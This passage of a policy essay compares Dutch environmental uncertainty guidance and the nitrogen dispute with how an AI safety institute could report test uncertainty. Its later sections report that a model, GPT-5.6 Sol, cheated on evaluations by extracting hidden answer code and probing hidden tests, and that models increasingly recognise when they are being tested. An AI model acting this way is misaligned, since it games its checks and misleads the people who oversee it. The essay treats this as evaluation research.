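Staff were reluctant partly for political reasons, not only because of old-fashioned ideas about science. A planning bureau is valuable to politicians largely because opposing parties accept its figures. Kunseler cites a study by Pesch and others on the underlying idea that experts can "objectify" political claims to make them comparable. If the coalition says its climate package is sufficient and the opposition disagrees, the agency can test both claims with the same calculation. It risks this position if it stresses how far its own choices reflect values, but keeping quiet about them risks a repeat of the 1999 controversy.

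Many staff members tried to avoid the problem by acting as "knowledge brokers", who present policy options and leave the choice to the client. They liked to write in an "if, then" form. For example, the ammonia team could write that if farmers followed the spreading rules, emissions were probably below the ceiling. This makes the assumption visible and leaves politics to the ministry, but the problem partly remains because somebody still has to decide which "ifs" go into the report.

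The experience of the spatial planning bureau RPB also gave PBL researchers a practical reason to stay on neutral ground, whatever they thought of post-normal science. Before the merger, RPB had been more openly critical and had taken its own positions on what policy should be. This drew a lot of criticism in policy circles, where people came to regard its research as not relevant enough. Kunseler quotes the researcher Willem Halffman, who explains that policymakers will not pay experts for long to organise opposition against them.

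Kunseler studied the agency while working for it, Petersen supervised her thesis, and Hajer sat on the examining committee. All three were committed to the more open style. People in that position can easily describe colleagues as resistant when those colleagues have sensible objections, such as having six weeks and no budget for a workshop. But Kunseler had access that an outsider would not have had, and she does not claim that the change succeeded. She concludes from the earlier studies that such a way of working cannot be established overnight.

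### The box-ticking objection

A checklist can also fail when nobody openly resists it. Suppose that at the end of a study, a project leader marks "mostly" six times, writes six short reasons and files the form. The team has followed the procedure, but nothing in the study has changed. The agency may even be worse off, because managers now believe that somebody has examined the uncertainties.

Followers of post-normal science have a particular reason to worry about this. *What is Post-normal Science?* (2023), a personal account by a researcher who finds the approach useful, describes it as difficult to translate into formulae or checklists. The Guidance is an attempt to do that. In the Detailed Guidance, the makers warned against rigid use and added that the document should not hinder analysts in their job and is also meant for self-education. But the Detailed Guidance is the longest of the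 documents, and someone who opens only the shortest will not see the warning.

The burdens that staff reported make some box-ticking likely. In 2001 RIVM employees complained about the length of the draft, and people tend to rush through a form they find too long. Scientists objected to the IPCC review for a different reason: they cared a great deal about the procedure and thought it was wrong. The 2001 participants also appreciated the draft's thoroughness, while the researchers in Hage's study valued stakeholder participation for the support it brought.

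The written reasons in the Mini-Checklist offer some protection against box-ticking, but only if somebody reads them. Project leaders have cause to take the forms seriously if a reviewer sends back even a few, but they will soon notice if nobody ever does. PBL could find out fairly cheaply whether staff fill in the forms with care by asking an outsider to compare a sample of them with the reports that followed. The claims that use has increased and attitudes have improved don't answer this question, because both could be true even if many staff were only ticking boxes.

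The state of the documents is only weak evidence about later use. In December 2025 the long questionnaire was still online, and its introduction still described PBL as "a part of" RIVM. The agency took the name PBL only after leaving RIVM, so somebody must have updated the name without correcting the rest of the sentence. Apparently nobody was maintaining the text very carefully. Staff may still have used the shorter documents, which the agency had revised in 2013.

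### The nitrogen dispute

In 2019 RIVM's calculations of ammonia and its deposition on nature, which had drawn much of the criticism in 1999, again caused a national dispute. The agency had separated from RIVM 14 years earlier, and there is no evidence that the Guidance governed these calculations. They are still a useful test of what two decades of attention to uncertainty had achieved, because RIVM itself had promised improvement in 1999.

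On 29 May 2019 the Council of State, acting as an administrative court, ruled that the government's system for permitting nitrogen emissions violated the European Habitats Directive. Permitting stopped, and farmers and builders protested. Farming organisations had long doubted RIVM's methods for measuring and calculating nitrogen, and parliament wanted somebody to examine the science. According to Tweede Kamer (2019), the government set up a new committee for this single task because the existing advisory bodies were not equipped for it. Leen Hordijk, an emeritus professor of environmental systems analysis at Wageningen, chaired the committee.

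In its first report, in March 2020, the committee, Adviescollege Meten en Berekenen Stikstof, judged the quality of the researchers' work sufficient and the data, methods and models suitable, also by international standards. In its final report that June, *Meer meten, robuuster rekenen* (2020) ("More measuring, sturdier calculating"), the committee upheld this judgment for national policy but declared AERIUS Calculator, the program used for permits, unfit for that purpose.

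An applicant who wants to build a barn enters its expected emissions in AERIUS, which calculates how much extra nitrogen will land on each hectare of protected nature. The threshold for counting a contribution was 0.005 mol per hectare per year, or about 0.07 grams of nitrogen. The committee found that the uncertainty at this scale was many times larger than the threshold and that no instrument could detect so small an amount at any distance from the source, so it called the result false certainty.

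*De kwaliteit van stikstofdata*, a paper for parliament (Hordijk, 2022), reports that models that calculate deposition on squares of half a kilometre to five kilometres across often have an uncertainty of "a factor of two", so an outcome of 20 means somewhere between 10 and 40. Hordijk expects calculations for a single hectare to be more uncertain still. Even with a factor of two, if AERIUS put a barn's contribution at 0.006 mol, the true value could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.012, on either side of the threshold.

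The second fault, which no uncertainty margin could have revealed, was that AERIUS treated roads and barns differently. It used a separate model for each, and it ignored deposition more than five kilometres from a road but set no such limit for barns. Only about 10% of nitrogen oxides and 30% of ammonia come down within 20 kilometres of the source, so the calculation left out most of the deposition from traffic. The committee thought this difference in treatment indefensible. In the Guidance's terms, it is a highly value-laden modelling choice because it affects who gets a permit.

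Several of the committee's other findings resemble those of 1999:

| Subject | Outside scientists in 1999 | Hordijk's committee in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Generally good enough for trends and for testing policy against targets | Good enough for national policy, but AERIUS Calculator is unfit for permits |
| Measurements | Too few for ammonia, with none of deposition on vegetation other than forest | Networks are minimal, and farming areas need more stations |
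| Margins of uncertainty | Rely heavily on expert judgement | Rely mostly on expert judgement about the inputs, which limits their value |
| Local differences | The *Milieubalans* contains little about variation between farms (for nitrate) | Local estimates of ammonia emissions ignore soil type and climate |

Some things had improved, despite what the table shows. RIVM now had a formal analysis of how errors in the inputs affect the national ammonia total, and it kept the result up to date. It corrected the committee's first report, which gave the uncertainty of that total as 17% when the current figure was 31%. That specialists made this mistake in a report about the quality of the figures suggests how easy it is to get such numbers wrong.

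Both sides of the 1999 quarrel could find support in the committee's conclusions. The committee found that measurements alone cannot replace the models, as Van Egmond had argued, and that good validation with measurements is crucial, as De Kwaadsteniet had argued. Reporting uncertainty had not led to the measurements needed for this. Hordijk notes that the air monitoring network had shrunk considerably since the 1980s and 1990s. He adds that more measuring adds knowledge only if it is done in the right places, with suitable equipment and often enough. In 2022 there was still no figure for the combined uncertainty of the whole chain, from farming activity to the effect on nature, though he understood that RIVM was working on one.

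The false certainty in the permits came from the government's low threshold as well as from the modellers. The government kept the threshold low because many small additions can together cause a large rise in deposition. Adviescollege Meten en Berekenen Stikstof accepted this reason and acknowledged that a threshold as wide as the model's uncertainty would be unworkable. It proposed calculating deposition for clusters of hectares with the same type of habitat, where the results would be more robust. It also suggested that the government could allow a higher threshold for individual permits if it set firm national targets for reducing emissions.

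The government took up part of the advice. *Problematiek rondom stikstof en PFAS* (2020), a letter from the Ministerie van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit to the upper house, announced an extension of the monitoring network, and the government later started a national research programme on nitrogen. But according to Hordijk, the cabinet did not adopt the proposals to group the hectares, to link permits to national policy or to use one model for all sources.

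Guidance for researchers cannot ensure that a government changes its demands when the science is too weak to meet them. In the invented ammonia case, the ministry agreed to a different question once it knew that the data were too weak. In the nitrogen dispute, the government kept its policy at the hectare level even after an official committee told it that science could not provide that much detail.

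## What an AI safety institute could expect

An AI safety institute tests advanced AI systems and tells its government what risks they pose. As with the *Milieubalans*, ministers may act on its findings before the research is complete, and some readers have a commercial or political interest in the figures. But the Dutch evidence comes from environmental research, so any conclusions about an AI safety institute are inferences.

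### How AI assessors state uncertainty now

The broadest recent assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, shared the report's secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

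Bengio and colleagues treat uncertainty differently depending on the subject. For the abilities of AI in 2030, they present four OECD scenarios, which range from stalled progress to systems that match human remote workers. They call all four plausible and attach no probabilities, so this is scenario uncertainty in the Dutch matrix. On whether AI will speed up its own development, they give percentages. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that six years of progress will soon fit into two, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%. Printing both figures is better than printing their average of 14%, because readers can see that the groups disagree. In each section, Bengio and colleagues also list the gaps in the evidence.

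Some of the wording is harder to use, such as the statement that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That could describe a chance of 1% or 60%. If nobody can estimate the chance, a minister needs to know that too.

Guidance on testing individual models has also appeared this year. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft from CAISI, the AI centre of the American standards body. The draft is voluntary and has a section on analysing and reporting results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) followed from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the United States and the European Union. The network wants evaluators to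 write down why they are running a test, define what they intend to measure, and acknowledge what they leave out. It advises having people check a sample of machine-graded answers, and warns that evaluators who choose automatic grading may come to favour what a machine can score easily.

The Canadian member of the AAIMES Network wrote the network's advice on reporting, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74–89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. It also recommends that evaluators disclose limitations, conflicts of interest and how far people checked the automatic scores.

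Many evaluators do not yet work this way. *Evaluation Cards*, a paper covering 101,843 results for 5,816 models, describes systematic gaps in what evaluators report. In *New Report*, the American centre at NIST warns that common ways of analysing test results can hide assumptions and misstate the uncertainty. Its statisticians tried an alternative on 22 models and three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). NIST reports that this method also shows how much each source contributes to the variation in scores, much like the variance shares in the ammonia example.

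The table compares current work with the six themes of the Mini-Checklist.

| Theme | What AI assessors already do or recommend | What the Dutch checklist would add |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | State the purpose of a test and what it leaves out | Other parties' views of the problem and links with other problems |
| Stakeholders | Ask governments, companies and civil society to review the international report; disclose conflicts of interest | A record of who has a stake in each test and what they disagree about |
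| Indicators | Justify the benchmark, compare it with others and check that it is not too easy | How much support the indicator has among politicians and the public |
| Knowledge base | List gaps in the evidence and check the quality of benchmarks | A comparison of the quality a decision needs with the quality available |
| Relevant uncertainties | Give confidence intervals, scenarios and limitations | One ranked overview, including choices that depend on values |
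| Communication | Adjust the amount of detail to the audience | What the uncertainty means for the decision, stated in the summary |

An institute would gain little from the Dutch statement on indicators, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more detailed advice. The Dutch guidance would help it most with framing, stakeholders and the overview of uncertainties. The network's document also leaves out how to interpret results and how to test AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Both subjects matter a great deal to ministers.

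### An AI estimate in the matrix

In June 2026 the nonprofit research group METR (2026) published a test that shows why this matters. METR had tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the figure does not measure how long the model can keep running.

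Sol often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
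|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, the standard rule | about 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows how one set of attempts can produce such different answers. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, so the 50% horizon must be below 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 40 hours. If the evaluators discard the four attempts that involved cheating, the model has solved three out of six, and the horizon is about 40 hours.

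The matrix separates three sources of uncertainty in the Sol estimate.

Source 1 is sampling error. A model may solve a task on one run and fail on the next, and another set of similar tasks would give a somewhat different result. METR can calculate this error, so it goes in the data row under statistical uncertainty. Its backing is rated fair, and it gets a B. Under the standard rule, the upper end of the interval is eight times the lower end.

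Source 2 is the scarcity of long tasks. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. It fits better in the recognised ignorance column than the statistical one because, although it has a probability attached, it is too wide to be a useful estimate. A related problem is that the estimate of over 270 hours lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. This source gets an A, with weak backing. It is knowledge-related, since somebody could create more long tasks.

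Source 3, the scoring rule, belongs in the context row because it determines what the test measures. A company that wants to hand a week of programming to the model should count cheating as failure, since it would not get the software it asked for, but a security official might reasonably count a successful exploit as a skill. The value-ladenness is therefore large, and the source gets an A. Its level is scenario uncertainty, with a "what if" answer for each rule.

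The nature of source 3 is harder to classify because research could reduce only part of the uncertainty. No experiment can establish what ought to count as success. It is also still unknown whether Sol could have solved those tasks honestly, but METR could learn something about that by repairing the bugs and rerunning the tasks. METR could also change the instructions, which it believes can influence the rate of cheating. The part that research could reduce goes under knowledge-related uncertainty, with weak backing.

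| Location | Statistical | Scenario | Recognised ignorance | Knowledge-related | Variability-related | Backing | Value-ladenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | | A3 | | A3 | | Weak: A3 | Large: A3 |
| Data | B1 | | A2 | B1, A2 | B1 | Fair: B1; weak: A2 | Small: B1, A2 |

The interval of 5–40 hours covers only source 1, and both of the other estimates lie outside it. Averaging the three estimates would not help, because the result (about 117 hours, if the last estimate is taken as 270) does not correspond to any scoring rule. If METR missed some of the cheating, it also counted those attempts as honest successes, which makes 11.3 hours too high.

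METR published all three estimates and stated that none was a robust measurement, so it had already done much of what the Dutch Guidance would require. The matrix would probably not have changed METR's conclusion, but it would have helped readers see that more runs would reduce the first source of uncertainty, while the second needs new tasks and the third needs a decision about what the test is for.

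METR nevertheless concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It relied for this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. A sentence for a minister could therefore read:

> GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for tests to establish how long a software task it can complete. Other evidence, some of it from OpenAI, suggests that it is not far ahead of the best existing models.

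This sentence leaves out the term "time horizon" because a minister could easily misread it, and leaves out the hour figures because people would probably quote one and forget the rest. The summary underneath should give both the 11.3-hour and 270-hour figures and explain why they differ. It should also include METR's judgement that Sol could not fully automate AI research, which matters more for policy than either number.

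### What the Dutch experience suggests

The table links each expectation to a Dutch finding. "Observed" means somebody reported the finding in the Netherlands. Applying it to an AI safety institute is still an inference.

| Expectation | Dutch finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring evidence with outside experts takes weeks of staff time | The TIMER workshop took up to 38 working days | Observed |
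| The short checklist takes hours rather than weeks | It has six statements, but nobody published the time it took | Inferred |
| Staff resist a long questionnaire | RIVM employees found the 2001 draft too comprehensive for every case | Observed |
| Use increases but remains uneven | In 2008 the developers reported growing use, though not yet fully in all projects | Observed, without figures |
| Officials ask what the uncertainty means for policy | Almost three quarters of survey respondents wanted more on implications, and 41% wanted more on sources and types | Observed in 27 people |
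| Open reporting gives some protection in a controversy | De Kwaadsteniet attacked figures that RIVM had published without margins | Inferred |

Training would probably take up the most staff time at the start. EFSA's courses took 16 hours per person, so a course of the same length for 20 evaluators would take 320 hours, or 40 working days. This estimate is based on training in food safety, and a course on six statements and a matrix could be shorter.

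Evaluators could resist forms more than people at RIVM did, because they already have to deal with the network's advice and the American draft, which overlap with the checklist. If an institute simply added the Dutch documents, evaluators would have to justify their benchmark twice. The institute would do better to delete the statement on indicators and refer to the existing advice.

Uneven use is most worrying if teams skip the checklist for their most important work. RIVM's staff had the least time when publishing on politically sensitive subjects, and an AI safety institute is likely to be under the greatest pressure when a powerful new model is about to come out. A team could then leave the checklist blank for a test whose results ministers will read, even if it fills it in carefully for minor tests.

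Officials will probably want both a clear answer and some idea of how to act on it. If they pick a single value, as some politicians do with the Outlook, they will probably pick the 11.3 hours, which follows METR's standard rule and looks precise. The institute can't prevent this, but it can avoid putting the number on its own in a headline.

Protection in a controversy is the least certain benefit. A critic who thinks the institute exaggerates could quote the 11.3 hours, and one who thinks it is too lenient could quote the 270. If the summary gives both figures, neither critic can accuse the institute of hiding one of them. But this would not help if a figure were mislabelled, as one was in the IPCC report. A completed form could also leak, and if the team had marked "hardly" on it and then stopped, a critic would have written evidence that the staff knew of a weakness.

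### Where the comparison is weak

Release dates leave evaluators less control over their time than most Dutch project leaders have. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on 9 July, 13 days after METR's post. Nobody could have filled the gap in the long tasks in those 13 days. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* calculates that a 270-hour task takes a person nearly seven working weeks, and somebody has to do the task or estimate its length before the test can use it.

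An institute can partly solve this by doing the slow work between releases. It uses the same tests for many models, so it could complete the Quickscan and the matrix once for each test and update them every year. When a new model arrives, the team would only have to record what is unusual about it, much as EFSA's assessors do for routine products. With this approach, evaluators would have known beforehand that long tasks were scarce, though they would not have predicted how often Sol cheated.

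Access is a harder problem. RIVM depended on other institutes for some of its data, but an AI evaluator may need the developer's permission to do any work on a model that is not public. METR received access to Sol, the model's written reasoning and information about incidents inside OpenAI. In return, it signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information.

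In the Dutch stakeholder table, OpenAI would be the supplier of the data, the subject of the study and a party with a large interest in the outcome. An AI safety institute would need rules that keep developers out of its methods, like the rules that keep the Dutch ministries out of PBL's. The problem is smaller with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NIST lists a US government assessment of one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

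Secrecy limits what an AI safety institute can put in the more detailed layers of a publication. A suspicious reader of a Dutch report can check the full calculation in the appendix, but AI evaluators have good reasons to withhold some of that detail. A description of how they got round a model's safeguards could help criminals, and developers can train new models on published test questions, which makes the test worthless. The AAIMES Network therefore separates what evaluators tell the public from what they tell trusted bodies such as governments, and from what they tell the developer.

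Petersen and colleagues want readers to be able to trace how a study reached its conclusions, but most readers cannot do so when the study relies on secret material. The institute could at least publish a list of what it has withheld and why. It could also let a reviewer with access to everything confirm that the public summary is consistent with the withheld material, though readers would still have to trust the reviewer.

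An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Ammonia in a field does not change when somebody measures it, and the closest Dutch equivalent is probably a farmer who follows the spreading rules while the inspector is watching. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish between a test and real use more often than they did a year earlier, and METR found that Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. An evaluator who runs the same test a thousand times will get a narrower interval, but will not learn how the model behaves when it does not expect a test. This uncertainty belongs under recognised ignorance, and it is easy to overlook because the statistics improve with each run.

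It also makes good results harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would have noticed something worse. METR would be more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In the ammonia example, by contrast, a lower measurement is better news. For some AI tests, the team would have to write down in advance which results would reassure it.

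The largest difference is in the rows for the model. The ammonia team has an emissions model and a legal ceiling, but an AI safety institute has no agreed way to calculate the probability of a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI from a test score. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers lack evidence on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of the newer risks. Developers' safety frameworks also typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

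An institute can still complete the matrix for the test itself, as in the Sol example. If it also wants to cover the risk, it should enter the missing link between score and harm as recognised ignorance in the row for model structure and give it an A. It could describe one possible route from ability to harm and ask which steps the test covers, but that choice of route would depend on values and on what the staff can imagine. An institute that filled these rows with confident numbers would repeat the mistake De Kwaadsteniet accused RIVM of making.

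Pedigree scores transfer more easily because they do not require a model of the risk. The criteria for emissions data suit the Sol estimate fairly well. Experts could ask whether software tasks are a good proxy for the ability that worries the minister, how many direct measurements there are, whether specialists accept the scoring method, and whether anyone has compared the result with performance in real work. On a quick reading, the estimate would score reasonably well on measurements of shorter tasks and poorly on validation. Someone who did not design the test should check the scores.

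### A trial for the first year

An institute could try the approach for a year before committing to it. If it expected to publish 12 evaluations in that time, the team for each one would complete a shortened Mini-Checklist and a matrix with no more than five sources of uncertainty, then decide whether to analyse uncertainty further. The institute would need to add two questions: what the developer supplied or refused to supply, and how the conclusion would change if the model had recognised that it was being tested.

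In the first two months, the institute would adapt the forms, train the teams and prepare a standing matrix for each of its main tests. An outside reviewer would also score the previous year's reports on the six themes, as a baseline for later comparison. The Dutch agency apparently never published such a comparison.

The teams would answer the questions on framing, stakeholders and the knowledge base before testing starts, and record any changes they make to the test as a result. After the test, they would draft a summary, complete the matrix and the statement on communication, and then revise the summary. An outsider would compare the two versions without knowing which came first. A team that knows the matrix is coming may already write a more careful draft, which would make the forms look less useful than they are.

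The institute should also check how well readers understand the summaries. It could divide 60 officials at random into two groups, give each group a different version, and ask what the test established, what it could not establish, and what might change the conclusion. Using separate groups would avoid the weakness in Bolhuis's study of the Outlook, where everyone read both versions in the same order.

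The institute can't easily test in a year whether the guidance would protect it in a controversy, but it can rehearse one. It would ask a knowledgeable critic to attack two of the published reports, then count how many of the serious objections the reports had already addressed. It should also ask its own staff for objections in private, since De Kwaadsteniet's criticism came from inside RIVM.

The institute should agree on the measures below before the trial begins. The thresholds are proposals and do not come from Dutch data.

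| What to measure | Success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time for each evaluation, excluding training | No more than two working days | Teams complete the forms after publication or drop tests to make time |
| Changes to the summary | At least 4 of the 12 summaries change in substance | Teams add general caveats and keep the same headline |
| Written reasons | A reviewer can tell from most of them why the team stopped | Teams mark "mostly" throughout and repeat the same reason |
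| Use under pressure | Teams complete the forms for the most important releases | The blank forms belong to the most urgent tests |
| Officials' understanding | Correct answers rise by at least 20 percentage points | Officials remember one number and not what it depends on |
| The critic's objections | The reports already address most of the serious ones | The critic finds a serious weakness that staff knew about and left out |

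The results would be uncertain. If 4 of 12 summaries changed, the 95% interval for the underlying share would run from about 14% to 61%. With 30 officials in each group, if the proportion of correct answers rose from 50% to 80%, the interval for the improvement would run from about 7 to 53 percentage points. The trial could detect a large effect on readers but might well miss a small one.

If the forms take too long but the summaries improve, the institute should shorten the forms and continue. If the summaries hardly change and the critic still finds serious omissions, it would do better to spend the time on outside review. If staff like the forms but officials understand the reports no better than before, the institute should not count that as success, because the trial is meant to help readers.
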